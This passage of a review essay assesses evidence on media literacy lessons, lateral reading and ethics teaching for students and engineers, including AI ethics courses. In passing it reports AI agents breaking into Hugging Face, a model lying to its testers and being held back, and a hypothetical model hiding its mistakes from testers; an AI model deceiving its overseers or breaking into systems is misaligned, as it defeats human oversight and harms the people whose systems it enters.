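None of these differences reached statistical significance. The closest was the improvement on the true Facebook post after the workshop (p = 0.056). That post was hard to judge without looking it up. Across both tests, students rated the false post higher than the true one, with averages of 3.6 and 2.6. Even after the workshop, they rated the true post at only 2.9. None of the five school subjects had a detectable effect on its own either, although only 18 students had the science lessons and 21 the art lessons.

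The clearest disappointment was how few students reported searching online during the test, although they had internet access. In April, 13% of the workshop group said they had used a tool such as Google or a reverse image search, about the same as in December (12%) and in the comparison group (15%). In earlier studies, more than half of students usually used such tools soon after the workshop.

Nygren and Efimova conclude that the teaching had no long-term effects, but their data don't support a claim that strong. They had planned for about 1,000 students, enough to detect an effect of 0.33 SD, but got fewer than half that many. Earlier classroom studies had found immediate effects of about 0.3 SD for the game and 0.65 SD for the workshop. If those effects faded as the rule from Watts and colleagues predicts, about 0.20 and 0.36 SD would remain, and this trial could easily have missed the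 game's effect. It also didn't test students right after the lessons, so it can't show whether they forgot what they had learned or never learned it.

Other weaknesses could have biased the results in either direction. The school administration selected the groups, and the researchers could not check how. The comparison students were further on in their schooling and more often in academic programmes, though they did no better on the first test. Some students complained that the questionnaire was too long, so fatigue may have made some answers careless.

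The trial also examined which students judged news well, regardless of what they had been taught. Students on vocational programmes rated true news 0.34 SD lower than those on academic ones, but rated false news about the same. Students who cared more about access to credible news were somewhat better at recognising true items, and those who placed more value on living in a democracy were somewhat better at rejecting false ones. Confidence in finding information online made no difference. These patterns suggest that teachers can't rely on students to know when they need help, though they don't show who gained from the lessons.

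In Uppsala University's *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions* (2025), Nygren recommends that source checking come up regularly and in different subjects. Other evidence supports this. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (2024), which combined 49 experiments, found larger effects for several sessions than for one, and the courses with lasting effects in Bihar and East Africa also had several sessions. But the Swedish subject lessons already spread the topic across the timetable to some extent, and they had no measurable effect. Regular practice is worth trying next, but none of these studies has shown that it works.

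### A rule that fits in one line

The problem may be that students have too much to remember. Media literacy lessons often give people a list of things to do, in one case ten. In *Rhyme or reason*, Dobber, Strikovic and Tulin (2026) replaced the list with a Dutch rhyme, "Voelt het raar? Dan is het niet waar!" (if it feels odd, it isn't true). They randomly assigned 504 Dutch adults to read the rhyme with a short explanation, conventional advice such as checking the source and searching for the facts, or an article about Formula 1 racing. Everyone then judged seven news posts.

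The rhyme group got 4.77 right on average, compared with 4.43 for the group given conventional advice and 4.40 for the group given the racing article. Two days later, the two taught groups scored 4.07 and 4.02 on seven new posts, so the rhyme's small advantage over conventional advice had gone. The new posts may have been harder, and the researchers did not retest the racing group, so they can't tell how much of the drop was due to forgetting.

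The rhyme would be poor advice on AI risk even if people remembered it. The news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face was true, though most people would have found it very odd. Lateral reading takes longer, but it can correct a wrong first impression.

The advantage from a single lesson in lateral reading also fades among adults. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a randomised trial with 2,666 German adults, who learned either to look up a news outlet or to search for a specific claim. Both lessons led to small improvements, some too small to distinguish from zero. Two weeks later, all groups had improved, including the one without a lesson, and the differences between them were no longer detectable.

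### Do the lessons make students distrust everything?

Dobber and colleagues cite several experiments in which media literacy advice made people more sceptical of accurate news as well as false news, and some scholars think such advice does more harm than good. Many studies can't settle this question because they mainly measure reactions to false items. For example, Maertens and colleagues found that the game Bad News had a large immediate effect, but they measured it only with ratings of misleading posts, so general suspicion could explain it. In a reanalysis cited by Nygren and Efimova, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that such games do not improve people's ability to tell true news from false.

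The evidence is more reassuring for lateral reading. The German trial found no sign that the lessons backfired. Learning to look up outlets reduced trust in untrustworthy ones, and learning to search for claims increased trust in trustworthy ones. In Sweden, the workshop group if anything became more willing to believe the true post. The course in Bihar made students only slightly more doubtful of true health stories.

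The difference probably arises because looking up a source can lead students to trust it. Students in Lincoln were suspicious of a plain website that asked for money, then found that the charity was a good one. A list of manipulation techniques gives students only reasons to doubt, even though honest writers also use techniques such as emotional language. Teachers can reduce the risk that students will distrust reliable sources by including some that look bad, as the Lincoln lesson did.

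In the Swedish school, students who scored higher on a scale of open-minded thinking were more sceptical of both true and false news, so open-mindedness may not protect students from general distrust. The scale had only five questions, all worded negatively (for instance, that people should ignore evidence against their basic beliefs), so it may have measured something other than open-mindedness. Still, a course on AI risk could produce the same general distrust. A student who dismisses everything that AI companies say about safety would also dismiss OpenAI's admission that its model had been deceptive.

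### Students with different politics

*Influence of Political Orientation on Civic Online Reasoning Strategies*, presented in April 2026, followed 364 American college students through a civics course that taught lateral reading. Students of all political views did about equally well on multiple-choice questions about the method. But when they had to evaluate online content, only liberal students used lateral reading more after the course than before. Liberal and unaffiliated students used Wikipedia more, but conservative students did not.

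Conservative students apparently learned the method but did not adopt it. One explanation is that they did not trust Wikipedia, where the course sent them to check claims. Lateral reading relies on outside sources that the reader already considers fair. The result needs repeating, because splitting 364 students by political views leaves fairly small groups, and a lack of measurable gain in one group doesn't prove that it differs from the others.

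If the explanation is right, teachers could let students choose which outside sources to consult, as long as they consult several that disagree politically. No trial described here has tested this. This approach would matter for teaching about AI risk, where a lesson that relied on a single outlet could fail to persuade some students.

### When a chatbot gives the answer

Wineburg pointed out in 2023 that readers could once recognise many dubious pages by their spelling mistakes and clumsy sentences, but that AI tools now let anyone produce fluent text. This strengthens the case for lateral reading, which doesn't depend on how a page looks or reads.

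The method is harder to apply when a student asks a chatbot and never visits a page. Lincoln Public Schools' *Stanford study is latest LPS effort to teach digital citizenship* lists the three questions that the Lincoln lessons taught students to ask: who is behind the information, what the evidence is and what other sources say. These questions still make sense for a chatbot's answer. Suppose a student asks a chatbot why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and the answer says that the model had lied to its testers and links to five articles. She should first open the links to see whether they support the answer. She may then find that most of them repeat the same newspaper report, so the five links amount to one or two sources. If the chatbot is ChatGPT, she should also remember that OpenAI made it. Asking a second chatbot helps less than it seems to, because that chatbot may draw on the same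 articles.

Lateral reading takes knowledge as well as method. Nygren and Efimova point to research in which people who read laterally without knowing much about a topic relied on low-quality sources. A student who has never heard of outside evaluators for AI models won't think to look for their findings.

Checking sources also takes effort when the student already has a fluent answer. *Moving Beyond Willpower* (2026), an article for academic librarians, says fact-checking strategies can work but criticizes them for depending on students' willpower. It recommends helping students change their information environment so that they come across better information. For AI news, that might mean following a few reliable reporters and independent evaluators instead of asking a chatbot about each headline. The Swedish result supports this criticism, since hardly any students used a search engine even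 during a test. The trials described here tested students on websites, posts and news items, so it is still unknown whether lessons in source checking make students more likely to check what a chatbot tells them.

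## Ethics courses for future engineers and scientists

Lessons in source checking help people judge what others have published, but students of engineering, computing and science will also produce things that others have to trust, and some will build advanced AI. Universities have taught these students ethics for decades, and evaluations show that they learn facts and rules more readily than how to reason about hard cases. Researchers know much less about what students can still do a year later, or how graduates act when an employer wants something that conflicts with what they were taught.

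### Where ethics fits in a technical degree

The most obvious format is a separate, term-long ethics course. It gives students time to work through several cases, but universities find it hard to run. Kopec, Magnani and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, explain that computing degrees have little room for another full course and few staff trained to teach one. Students also often find compulsory ethics courses annoying or irrelevant to computing.

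Embedded ethics places one or two class sessions on ethics inside a technical course, often taught by a philosopher. A student might learn on Monday how to train a program that ranks job applicants, then discuss on Wednesday what would make the ranking fair. If several courses do this, students return to ethics throughout the degree. Harvard University was an early adopter, and its staff described their pilot in *Embedded EthiCS* (2018). In each course, over 80% of students found the sessions interesting, and comments were mostly enthusiastic. These results show that the format was popular, but they don't measure what students learned.

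Research integrity training teaches researchers about topics such as who counts as an author, how to handle data and how to treat human and animal subjects. In the early 1990s, after serious cases of misconduct, American science agencies made this training compulsory for researchers who receive certain grants. Because of this, researchers have evaluated it more often than the newer lessons on AI.

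### Knowledge comes more easily than judgement

Antes, Murphy and colleagues (2009), in *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences*, combined 26 evaluations and found a modest overall effect. Logan Watts and colleagues (2017), a different team from the Watts, Hart and Bailey who studied fadeout, repeated the exercise with 66 studies in *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?* The average effect depended heavily on what the evaluators had tested:

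| Outcome | Average effect (SD) | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of rules and concepts | 0.78 | 27 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.39 | 47 |
| Moral judgement | 0.25 | 13 |

On a knowledge test, students might have to identify which of several activities does not count as a contribution to a scientific paper, and they can learn the answer in an afternoon. Reasoning and judgement are harder to improve because students have to weigh considerations in a case and justify a decision. An evaluation of a course on AI risk could therefore find a large effect by testing whether students remember what a safety committee does, without showing that they can judge whether a particular committee would work.

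Combining these outcomes can also produce misleading advice about course length. In the 2017 review, courses of under 8 hours had an average effect of 0.61 SD, compared with 0.39 for those of 16 hours or more. Katsarov and colleagues (2021), who reviewed research integrity training, suspected that many of the short courses tested knowledge while many of the long ones tested judgement. In their own analysis, courses of more than five hours did better than shorter ones when all outcomes were combined, but longer courses did no better on knowledge or judgement alone.

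The quality of the studies is another reason for caution. Katsarov and colleagues found signs that evaluations without a comparison group overestimated gains, especially in knowledge, as did those with low response rates. *Modalities for teaching responsible and ethical conduct of research online* describes the effects of ethics training in science and in companies as modest at best, though possibly improving. It adds that results are hard to compare because evaluators define and measure courses differently and leave out many details.

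Neither average measures how much students retained. Katsarov and colleagues recorded 13 features of each course, including its length and the mix of men and women, but not how long after the teaching students were tested. Under the rule for forecasting delayed effects among young children, the gain in knowledge would shrink to about 0.42 SD after six to twelve months and the gain in judgement to about 0.18 SD, but these figures are only a guess for adults in ethics courses.

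### Practice that involves the learner's feelings

Katsarov and colleagues defined research integrity narrowly, so only 13 of the 66 studies in the 2017 review met their criteria. They added 17 others, for a total of 75 effects from 30 studies, and sorted the courses by how students dealt with ethical problems. Suppose the topic is a doctoral student whose supervisor tells her to leave an awkward measurement out of a paper. In what they call a theoretical course, the lecturer explains the principle of honest reporting. In a deliberative course, the class debates whether leaving the measurement out would be wrong. In a practical course, one participant plays the student and another plays the supervisor, who will write the student's reference. The participant playing the student has to put a refusal into words, and may notice a strong wish to agree.

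Practical courses had the largest effects, which Katsarov and colleagues call their most important finding. The advantage appeared for knowledge as well as judgement, which they had not expected. It held across different methods, including role play, personal assessment with coaching and an interactive novel. Courses that relied mainly on intellectual deliberation were significantly less effective, although many teachers of research integrity regard discussing cases as the best method.

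This doesn't necessarily contradict the review of randomised trials by Noetel, Basarkod and their colleagues, which favoured discussion over lectures, because the two reviews compare discussion with different things. In most of those trials the comparison group had no ethics lessons, so discussion could succeed by being better than nothing. Katsarov and colleagues compared courses with one another, and found that deliberation had smaller effects than practice. They didn't find that deliberation had no effect or that lectures were better. Courses that avoided concrete cases also did worse on knowledge.

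The outcomes and students also differ. The randomised trials, which included school pupils, measured moral sensitivity, reasoning and motivation. Research integrity training also has to teach rules, and Katsarov and colleagues found individual study more useful than group work for knowledge of rules. Role play usually involves a lot of discussion too. It is therefore sensible for a teacher to keep the discussion and add an exercise in which students have to act on their view against some resistance. The Bihar course used such an exercise, a family dinner in which one student played a parent repeating a false claim.

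Courses in which learners applied official guidelines did better on knowledge but not on judgement, and across all outcomes the courses without guidelines did best. Katsarov and colleagues suggest that people resist conclusions they haven't reached for themselves, or stop thinking once they have the answer. A lecturer who begins with an AI company's published safety rules may run into the same problem. It might work better to let students decide first what should happen to a deceptive model, then compare their answer with the rules.

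These details are less certain than the broad advantage of practice. The analysts tried hundreds of statistical models and kept those that explained the most with the fewest factors. Their best model for judgement explained 98% of the variation between studies, which is suspiciously high for so few evaluations. No one randomly assigned learners to the three kinds of course, and practical courses may have had more enthusiastic teachers. But the advantage of practice held when the analysts left out individual studies.

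Students made no significant gains on the Defining Issues Test in any of the included studies, even where they improved a great deal on other measures. A few hours on research ethics may be too narrow to change how someone thinks about general moral dilemmas, such as whether Heinz should steal a drug to save his wife. Or the tests written for the courses may have been too close to what teachers had covered, a problem that inflated effects in many of the school trials.

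### What embedded ethics has been shown to do

The introductory AI course at Northeastern University in Boston includes a good example of an embedded unit. Students first use the Moral Machine, a website where users choose whom a self-driving car should hit when it can't avoid everyone. They discuss which features of each case matter, and whether a survey of public opinion is a good guide for programming cars. Then they list the people a self-driving car affects and suggest changes that would reduce the conflicts between them. A second session covers bias in automated decisions, such as a tool that screens families for child welfare investigations. Afterwards each student analyses another application, such as autonomous weapons, and describes the worst that could happen if it spread widely.

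In autumn 2021 Kopec and colleagues surveyed students before and after such units in five courses. Of 431 students, 189 gave usable answers both times. They rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Statement (shortened) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Values enter technology design at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 |
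| Whatever the law permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Designers need experts from other fields | 4.54 | 4.61 |
| I was sure before I enrolled that I wanted to study computing | 3.63 | 3.71 |

The last statement was a check, because no ethics lesson can change how sure someone was before university. Agreement with it still rose by 0.08, as much as agreement that designers should consider moral implications. After allowing for that drift, only the changes on the first and third statements remained statistically significant. The teaching could plausibly have caused those two changes, since the units were meant to show that design choices involve values and that the law doesn't settle every moral question.

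Students also thought the unit had made them better at noticing ethical implications (4.13) and more motivated to deal with them at work (4.03). Few agreed that it had improved their programming (2.58), so they weren't approving of everything. But the study had no comparison group and no later survey, and students who feel better at noticing ethical problems may not notice any more of them. Kopec and colleagues acknowledge that only a study following students into jobs could show whether the attitudes hold up under pressure there.

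The University of Toronto has done more to answer such objections. Its first study compared 217 students who had two ethics units in a programming course with 624 others. According to Somerset's notes on the paper, the taught students afterwards scored 32.39 on a combined measure of interest in ethics and confidence in dealing with it, against 28.21 for the others. The comparison group makes this better evidence than Northeastern's, but it is still evidence about interest and confidence, and students could gain in both without getting better at analysing cases.

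Diane Horton and her colleagues at Toronto then looked at how many units students need. According to the abstract in the University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations*, more is not necessarily better, and a modest number spread over a degree may be enough to sustain students' positive attitudes and confidence. That is useful when timetables are crowded and many students are involved. Enrolment in the university's computing courses with ethics units exceeded 8,000 in a single academic year, according to the university.

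The meta-analyses are less favourable to embedding. Both the 2009 and the 2017 reviews found smaller effects when teachers embedded research integrity in other courses than when they taught it separately, possibly because a separate course covers more topics. Yet supporters of embedding argue that students soon forget an isolated ethics course, and a test at the end of term wouldn't detect this. The reviews compared different courses taken by different people, so they can't establish which approach is better. For a department that has only two hours for ethics, the two options aren't equivalent anyway.

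### AI ethics in university courses

The fullest survey of AI ethics teaching at universities is a review by Perez-Medina, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics in AI Engineering Education*. They selected 25 studies, dated 2021 to May 2025, from 4,031 publications. Fourteen described whole courses, which ran from 20 hours to 14 weeks. Nine described sets of class sessions lasting 2 to 8 hours, and the other two described a 10-hour workshop and a two-hour activity. Twenty of the 25 reported improvements in areas such as recognising bias or reflecting on how to use AI.

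That success rate is less impressive than it looks, because only five of the studies had a control group. The most common sources of data were questionnaires given after the teaching (17 of 88 sources) and students' discussions or reflections (15). Follow-up surveys appeared three times, and such surveys may only collect feedback. Perez-Medina and colleagues found larger gains in full courses than in class sessions, but the studies used such different measures that this ranking is only a plausible guess.

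In these studies, "improvement" often means that students said they had improved. After a chemical engineering laboratory session that used ChatGPT, 85% of students agreed that they better understood how to use such tools ethically. In an ethics course with role play, 84.6% found it effective for learning to handle moral dilemmas. Students who explored a database of real AI failures gave more weight to safety and accountability afterwards, and two-thirds felt more motivated to study responsible AI. Of the three exercises, this one is the closest to AI risk. Several of the other studies covered plagiarism or students' own use of AI in essays, which are reasonable subjects but require very little judgement of what AI companies do.

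*Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula* (Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari, 2025) describes a machine learning course at the University of Colorado Boulder, mainly for graduate students, that included ethical questions in the homework. In one assignment, students predicted which job applicants would be hired, using the sound of their voices and bodily measurements taken during the interviews. In the final project, teams built a system to detect depression from speech, tested whether it was biased or leaked personal information, and tried ways to reduce the bias.

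The researchers sent surveys to 86 students in the first and last weeks of the course in spring 2024. Only 38 answered the first survey and 66 the second, and 33 answered both. The surveys had 28 statements to rate and three short essay questions. In one, students had to raise questions and concerns about a technology company's plan to interview only the ten candidates that its algorithm ranked highest. The researchers scored how deeply each essay discussed each theme, from 0 for no mention to 3 for an analysis of tensions and trade-offs.

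Ratings of the statements did not change significantly. Students' support for considering ethics in design started at 2.49 out of 3, which left little room to rise. Average depth in the essays rose from 1.40 to 1.60, while the number of themes students raised stayed about the same. Students had apparently learned to say more about each concern but not to notice more concerns, which suggests some progress in judgement but little in moral sensitivity. The gain in depth is roughly 0.4 SD, but there was no comparison group of untaught students, so some of it may be ordinary growth.

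The raters agreed on the depth of students' comments about fairness only about half the time, so the researchers dropped that theme, even though the course had spent a whole lecture on it. The researchers also couldn't tell whether students had used AI to write their essays, which would be a much bigger problem for a course that relies on unsupervised essays now.

Students' ratings had almost no correlation with the depth of their essays, which may be the most useful finding for other teachers. A student could strongly agree that designers must prevent harm and still have nothing specific to say about a biased hiring system. If that is generally true, an attitude survey like Northeastern's gives little idea of how well students reason.

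| Programme | What the evaluators measured | Untaught comparison group | Later follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard pilot | Interest in the sessions | No | No |
| Northeastern | Attitudes and self-rated ability | No | No |
| Toronto | Interest, confidence and experience in work placements | Yes | Yes, during placements |
| Colorado | Attitudes and depth of short essays | No | No |

None of these evaluations retested students' reasoning months later. University courses on AI safety are much newer and have a different aim.

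### What happens at work

Of these studies, Toronto's follow-up comes closest to examining graduates in their jobs. The researchers asked students on industrial or research placements whether they had come across ethical issues and whether the units had helped. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative* describes the team's comparison of students who took the units with a control group, both in class and during placements. Horton and her colleagues concluded that units can help students recognise and deal with ethical issues at work, but called for further research. The evidence consists of students' own reports from short placements, where interns rarely have to risk their careers to raise an objection.

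Even so, workplaces are a reasonable place to look for effects, because the ethical questions there are often ordinary. Interviews with 33 engineering undergraduates about their work experience contradicted the common belief that ethical questions rarely arise outside famous disasters. Lessons based only on exploding cars or runaway AI systems could leave students unprepared for a manager who asks them to omit a failed test from a summary.

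Training for working researchers has had disappointing results. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers’ use of questionable research practices* describes an attempt to discourage habits such as reporting only the analyses that gave the desired result. The technique drew on social science findings about how people change, but it did not work as predicted. If anything, it seemed to encourage participants to rationalise what they did. The paper also cites evidence that integrity training can make people overconfident about their own ethics, and it suggests reforming research institutions instead of concentrating on individuals. That may be right, but the failure of one technique doesn't show that institutional reform would succeed.

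Business ethics teaching is relevant because its students face commercial pressure directly. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Business Ethics Instruction* combined 25 programmes and found a minimal effect on ethical perceptions, behaviour or awareness. A later review, *What is Working, What is Not, and What We Need to Know* (2017), was more positive about focused workshops for professionals, perhaps because participants could apply the lessons to familiar situations. It also found considerable problems with the measures many evaluators used.

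Measures of behaviour need particular care. Katsarov and colleagues found that gains in behaviour tended to be larger than gains in judgement, but they counted people's plans and confidence as behaviour. An engineer who says she would report a safety problem may not do so when her team's bonus depends on a launch.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company finds that a model conceals its mistakes from testers. A good ethics course could have helped her see that the problem affects people outside the company, and that a legal product can still do harm. It could have taught her to describe the evidence without exaggeration and to find out who is responsible for such decisions. If she had practised talking to a manager who wanted to move on, she might also find that conversation easier to start. All of this makes the company's leaders more likely to hear about the problem.

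An ethics course can't give an engineer the authority to delay a release, protect her from losing her job, or change what her manager is paid for. The Ford coordinator who voted against recalling the Pinto had a say in the decision, but by his own account working at Ford had dulled his concern. A few hours of teaching years earlier would have had to compete with that influence every day.

When a company says it trains its staff in ethics, even students who never work for an AI company can ask what happens to an employee who objects, whether anyone outside her team hears the objection, and who can stop the release.

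## AI ethics courses in schools

School lessons may be the only teaching most teenagers get about the risks of AI, since few will take a university ethics course and fewer will work for an AI company. Most American educators now say that their high schools teach students to use AI responsibly. But researchers have evaluated few of these lessons, mostly in small studies without a comparison group. The lessons deal mainly with systems that treat people unfairly or expose their data, and much less with how people keep control of advanced AI.

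### Surveys, guidelines and a planned test

In December 2024 the US Department of Education asked public school leaders whether their students learned about the ethical or appropriate use of AI. Child Trends' *Most Schools Don’t Teach AI Ethics to All Students* reports that 14% said all their students did, 29% said some did and 44% said none did. Langreo's *Are AI Literacy Lessons Now the Norm?* (2026) reports much higher figures from a survey of 499 teachers, principals and district leaders a year later. Nearly 8 in 10 said high school students in their district had lessons on what AI is and how to use it responsibly, and 73% said the same of grades 6 to 8.

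Schools have probably expanded this teaching, but by less than the jump from 14% suggests. A district where a few students take an optional class could count towards the newer figure, but a school leader there would have answered "some" in the older survey. In 2024, "all" and "some" answers together made up 43%, which included schools for younger children, who are less likely to get such lessons. Neither survey measures how good the lessons are. Benjamin Riley, who founded a think tank that explains generative AI, told Education Week that AI literacy teaching often has a "pro-hype" slant and mentions the drawbacks only in passing.

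In June 2026 the European Commission and the OECD published *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, a framework for teaching AI literacy, which means understanding how AI systems work, what they can do and how to judge their use. It contains 19 competences in four groups: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it (OECD / European Union, 2026). Each competence has three levels, each with a classroom activity. For the competence on bias, beginners discuss what data about a person leave out, and intermediate learners examine why facial recognition works better for some groups than for others. Rowe (2026) explains in the framework that ethics is part of every competence rather than a separate topic. The activities are suggestions that countries can adapt, and nobody has tested them as a programme.

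The OECD also plans to test 15-year-olds on media and AI literacy in 2029 as part of PISA, its international comparison of students. *PISA 2029 Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy (MAIL) Assessment Framework* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026), a first draft, describes a sample task in which a student receives instructions in a chat tool, opens a news website and can search for other sources in new tabs, which is close to lateral reading. The results will show how well students in each country do on such tasks, but not which lessons helped them, because PISA doesn't assign lessons at random or retest the same students.

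### An AI judge for a drawing contest

Stump, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Thinking*, evaluated Responsible AI for Computational Action (RAICA), a curriculum for middle and high school computing classes, developed mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. As students build projects with AI tools, they repeatedly consider whom a project affects, what good or harm it could do and which values should guide its design.

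In a unit on social robots, students hear scenarios about data privacy, stand somewhere on a line between "worth it" and "not worth it", and explain their choice to a partner. In a unit on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, students argue in groups for or against the models in roles the teacher assigns, and later vote by their own opinions. Before building a project, students fill in a chart of the people it might affect and choose from ten values, such as fairness and privacy. The curriculum doesn't encourage teachers to promote a view on any of these questions, so it is not directive teaching.

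Students took an active part. Observers made 44 records of parts of lessons in which students worked on their designs. Students were discussing, building or developing ideas in 33 of these records, and just listening or watching in three.

In the test of ethical thinking, students read about a school that was considering using an AI system to judge its annual drawing contest. They had to name the people the system would affect and its possible benefits and harms, and the researchers counted the answers. Only 29 students, from two private schools, took the test both before and after the unit on robots. The average number of affected people or groups that students named rose from 1.00 to 1.14, benefits rose from 1.93 to 1.96, and harms fell from 2.00 to 1.86. All three changes could easily be due to chance.

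Stump and colleagues nevertheless see signs of growing awareness in the kinds of answers students gave. The share of harms that concerned people's feelings about being judged by an AI rose from 5% to 11%, but with 29 students naming about two harms each, that is a difference of roughly three answers. The share that concerned inaccurate judging fell from 27% to 14%, and the most common benefit in both tests was that an AI judge would be less biased. The researchers suggest that students may have been thinking of human judges who favour their friends. These shifts are too small to show that the unit changed students' minds in either direction.

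The scoring method may have hidden some progress. Suppose a girl writes before the unit that the AI might be unfair and might make mistakes. Afterwards she writes only that it might prefer drawings like those in its training data, which would put a student who draws in another tradition at a disadvantage. Her reasoning has improved, but her count of harms has dropped from two to one. A count would also have missed the greater depth of the Colorado students' essays. The questions also came at the end of a questionnaire that took about 19 minutes, so some students may have been tired. And with only 29 students, the researchers were unlikely to detect a gain much smaller than half an SD.

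A short quiz after a lesson in another unit gave a clearer result. Only 59% of 97 students could explain that a stakeholder is anyone a project affects. 28% thought it meant people who use the project or benefit from it, and the rest misunderstood it in other ways, for example as the owner of the organisation. A student who thinks only of users would overlook many of the people at risk from an advanced AI system.

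### College credit in twelve high schools

An American course for older students covers more about how people should govern AI. *A Human-Centered Approach to Ethical AI Education in Underresourced Secondary Schools* (Kuskova, Howell and colleagues, 2026) describes a responsible AI course that the University of Notre Dame offers free to high schools with many students from low-income families. The course counts towards a college degree. Each week students watch about an hour of recorded lectures, have lessons with a teacher at their school and join an online discussion led by an undergraduate. The undergraduates also mark the students' work under a professor's supervision.

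The cases come from areas such as hiring, health care and surveillance. Students say under what conditions an organisation should use a system, what harm it could do and what safeguards it needs. They also debate policies and do role-plays about governance. Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to decide which patients a doctor sees first. A student might accept this only if a nurse can overrule the system and someone regularly checks whether it makes certain groups wait longer. She would then be designing oversight for the system, which students in the other courses seldom seem to do.

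Nearly 180 students from 12 schools completed the course in its first year, a completion rate of 97.8%. That rate is high for a demanding course, although college credit and weekly support gave students good reasons to stay.

The evidence about learning comes from end-of-course surveys. The 122 students who answered, about two-thirds of the total, gave an average rating of 4.65 out of 5 for how much the course had made them think critically about responsible AI. Eight school teachers gave an average of 4.88 for how meaningful it was to students, while 12 of the undergraduates gave 3.92. The undergraduates had read the students' assignments, which gives their lower rating some weight, though they may have been comparing the assignments with their own classmates' work.

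Kuskova and colleagues conclude that schools can deliberately teach ethical judgement. They may be right, but students' ratings of a course can't establish it, and the researchers say that the surveys do not directly measure learning. The study also had no test before the course and no comparison group of untaught students. Students define responsible AI at the beginning of the course and return to that definition at the end, so a better evaluation could have both texts scored by raters who didn't know when each was written. The researchers planned to make some improvements to the evaluation in a second run in autumn 2026.

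### A randomised trial in China

*Promoting Middle School Students' Ethical Awareness of AI*, a paper presented in Los Angeles in April 2026, has the strongest design, a cluster-randomised trial of a school-based AI ethics workshop with 1,500 middle school students in urban China. The researchers also hope to produce a sound measure of AI ethics for Chinese schools. The conference abstract gives no effect sizes. Its preliminary finding is that students and the school principal see a critical need for such workshops, which is a reason to offer one but doesn't show that it works.

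Even with 1,500 students, the trial may miss a modest effect. If the researchers randomly assigned whole classes of 40, and a tenth of the variation in scores lay between classes, the trial would provide about as much information as one with 300 individually assigned students. It could then reliably detect an effect of about 0.3 SD, or a somewhat smaller one if the analysis adjusted for earlier scores. The average effect in the large review of character education was 0.24 SD. The abstract also mentions only one principal, so the trial may have taken place in a single school, where taught and untaught students could talk about the workshop.

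If the researchers measure awareness only by asking students whether they agree with ethical statements, a good result may be weak evidence that the students reason well, as in the Colorado course.

### Knowledge and reasoning can move separately

*An Effectiveness Study of Teacher-led AI Literacy Curriculum in K-12 Classrooms* compares 89 middle school students who took a 30-hour course on topics such as machine learning and neural networks with 69 students from the year before the course began. Few evaluations include a group that was not taught. Two American technology teachers gave the course after about 50 hours of training, including a summer camp where they practised teaching the material.

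Taught students and comparison students started at about the same level, but the taught students then averaged 64% on a multiple-choice test of AI concepts, against 56% for the others, an effect of roughly 0.6 SD. The researchers also report 0.88 SD, but this is the taught students' improvement over time, and the comparison students improved by 0.28 SD without any lessons. Some of the 0.6 SD difference may be due to timing, because ChatGPT came out during the taught students' school year and people began talking about AI much more. The students were not tested again later, but the forecasting rule from trials with younger children would predict an effect of about 0.3 SD after six to twelve months.

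Students in this course also examined biased data and discussed its consequences, but the researchers did not score their ethical reasoning. They did measure attitudes, and counted more positive feelings about AI and careers as a success. That would be a poor goal for a course on AI risk, since a student can become more enthusiastic about AI without becoming better at judging it.

A smaller study had the opposite pattern. According to the abstract of *Learning to Code, Learning to Care*, fifth-graders who attended five informal sessions of coding, design and discussion about fairness and accountability showed strong, thoughtful ethical reasoning but improved only modestly in their knowledge of AI. They may have reasoned just as well before the sessions, since ten-year-olds have already argued about fairness for years. Still, the result suggests that children can discuss the ethics of AI before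 they know much about the technology.

Gaps in older students' knowledge become more visible when they have to explain a technical cause. *Learning Outcomes* analysed 166 answers from middle school students who had studied how AI systems moderate online discussions. The students compared two systems. Three boys had trained one on their own list of banned words and never updated it. The other used a list from a varied group of students at several schools and kept adapting to new language. About 74% of students said the boys' system was more likely to be biased, but many confused bias caused by who supplied the data with bias caused by how people had labelled the data.

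The choice was easy because every detail favoured the second system. A harder question would have been who checks a system that keeps changing. If the system learned from users' complaints, a group of students could report a classmate's harmless messages until it began to block them. Students who learned only that adaptive systems are better than fixed ones would miss this danger.

Even a one-hour session can prompt useful discussion. *Hands-on, Interactive AI Ethics Education in a STEM Summer Program* (Rahman and Hynes, 2026) describes one for 16- to 18-year-olds who had won places on a science programme. Small groups discussed cases such as facial recognition in schools and wrote down a decision with reasons. They were often cautious about using the systems and stressed the need for human oversight. The researchers report that students were more aware of bias and privacy afterwards, but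 there was no comparison group, and the surveys before and after the session had different questions.

The table compares the seven evaluations:

| Course | Students in the main analysis | Main evidence | Untaught group | Delayed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAICA | 29 | Number of affected people, benefits and harms named | No | No |
| Notre Dame course | 122 | Students' ratings at the end | No | No |
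| Chinese workshop | 1,500 | Ethical awareness | Yes, by lot | Not stated |
| 30-hour AI literacy course | 158 | Test of AI concepts, attitudes | Yes, from the previous year | No |
| Five sessions for fifth-graders | Not stated | AI knowledge, ethical reasoning | Not stated | Not stated |
| Content moderation unit | 166 | Scored explanations of bias | None described | None described |
| One-hour summer session | 67 | Surveys and groups' written decisions | No | No |

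### Risks that the lessons leave out

Bias appears in nearly all these courses, and privacy in several. The OECD and EU competences also cover inaccurate answers, copyright, energy use and the question of which parts of an essay a student should write without AI. The risks most closely connected with advanced AI get much less attention:

| Risk | In the OECD and EU competences | In the evaluated courses |
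|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over an AI system | Correcting or overriding a tool that makes mistakes | Human oversight of automated decisions, at Notre Dame |
| Deliberate misuse | Disinformation on social media | Surveillance, but apparently no cyberattacks or weapons |
| Concentration of power | Companies and institutions that use AI to serve their own interests | Little or nothing |
| Oversight of AI companies | Little or nothing | Possibly in the governance exercises at Notre Dame |

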